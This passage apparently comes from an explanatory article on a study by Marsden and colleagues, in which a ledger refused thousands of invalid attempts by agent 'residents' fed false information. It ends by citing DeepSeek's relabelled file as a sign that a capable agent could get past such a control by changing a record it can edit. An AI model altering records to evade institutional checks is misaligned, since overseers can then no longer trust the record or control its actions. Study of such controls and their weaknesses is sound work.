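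In a harder test, the researchers gave the original residents false information. Residents that trusted it made 5,455 invalid attempts, all of which the ledger refused. These residents still wasted about 900 actions per run, so the ledger protected the record but not their productivity. Marsden and colleagues did not test a capable agent trying to get around the ledger. DeepSeek's relabelled file suggests that such an agent could succeed if the institution relies on a record the agent can change.
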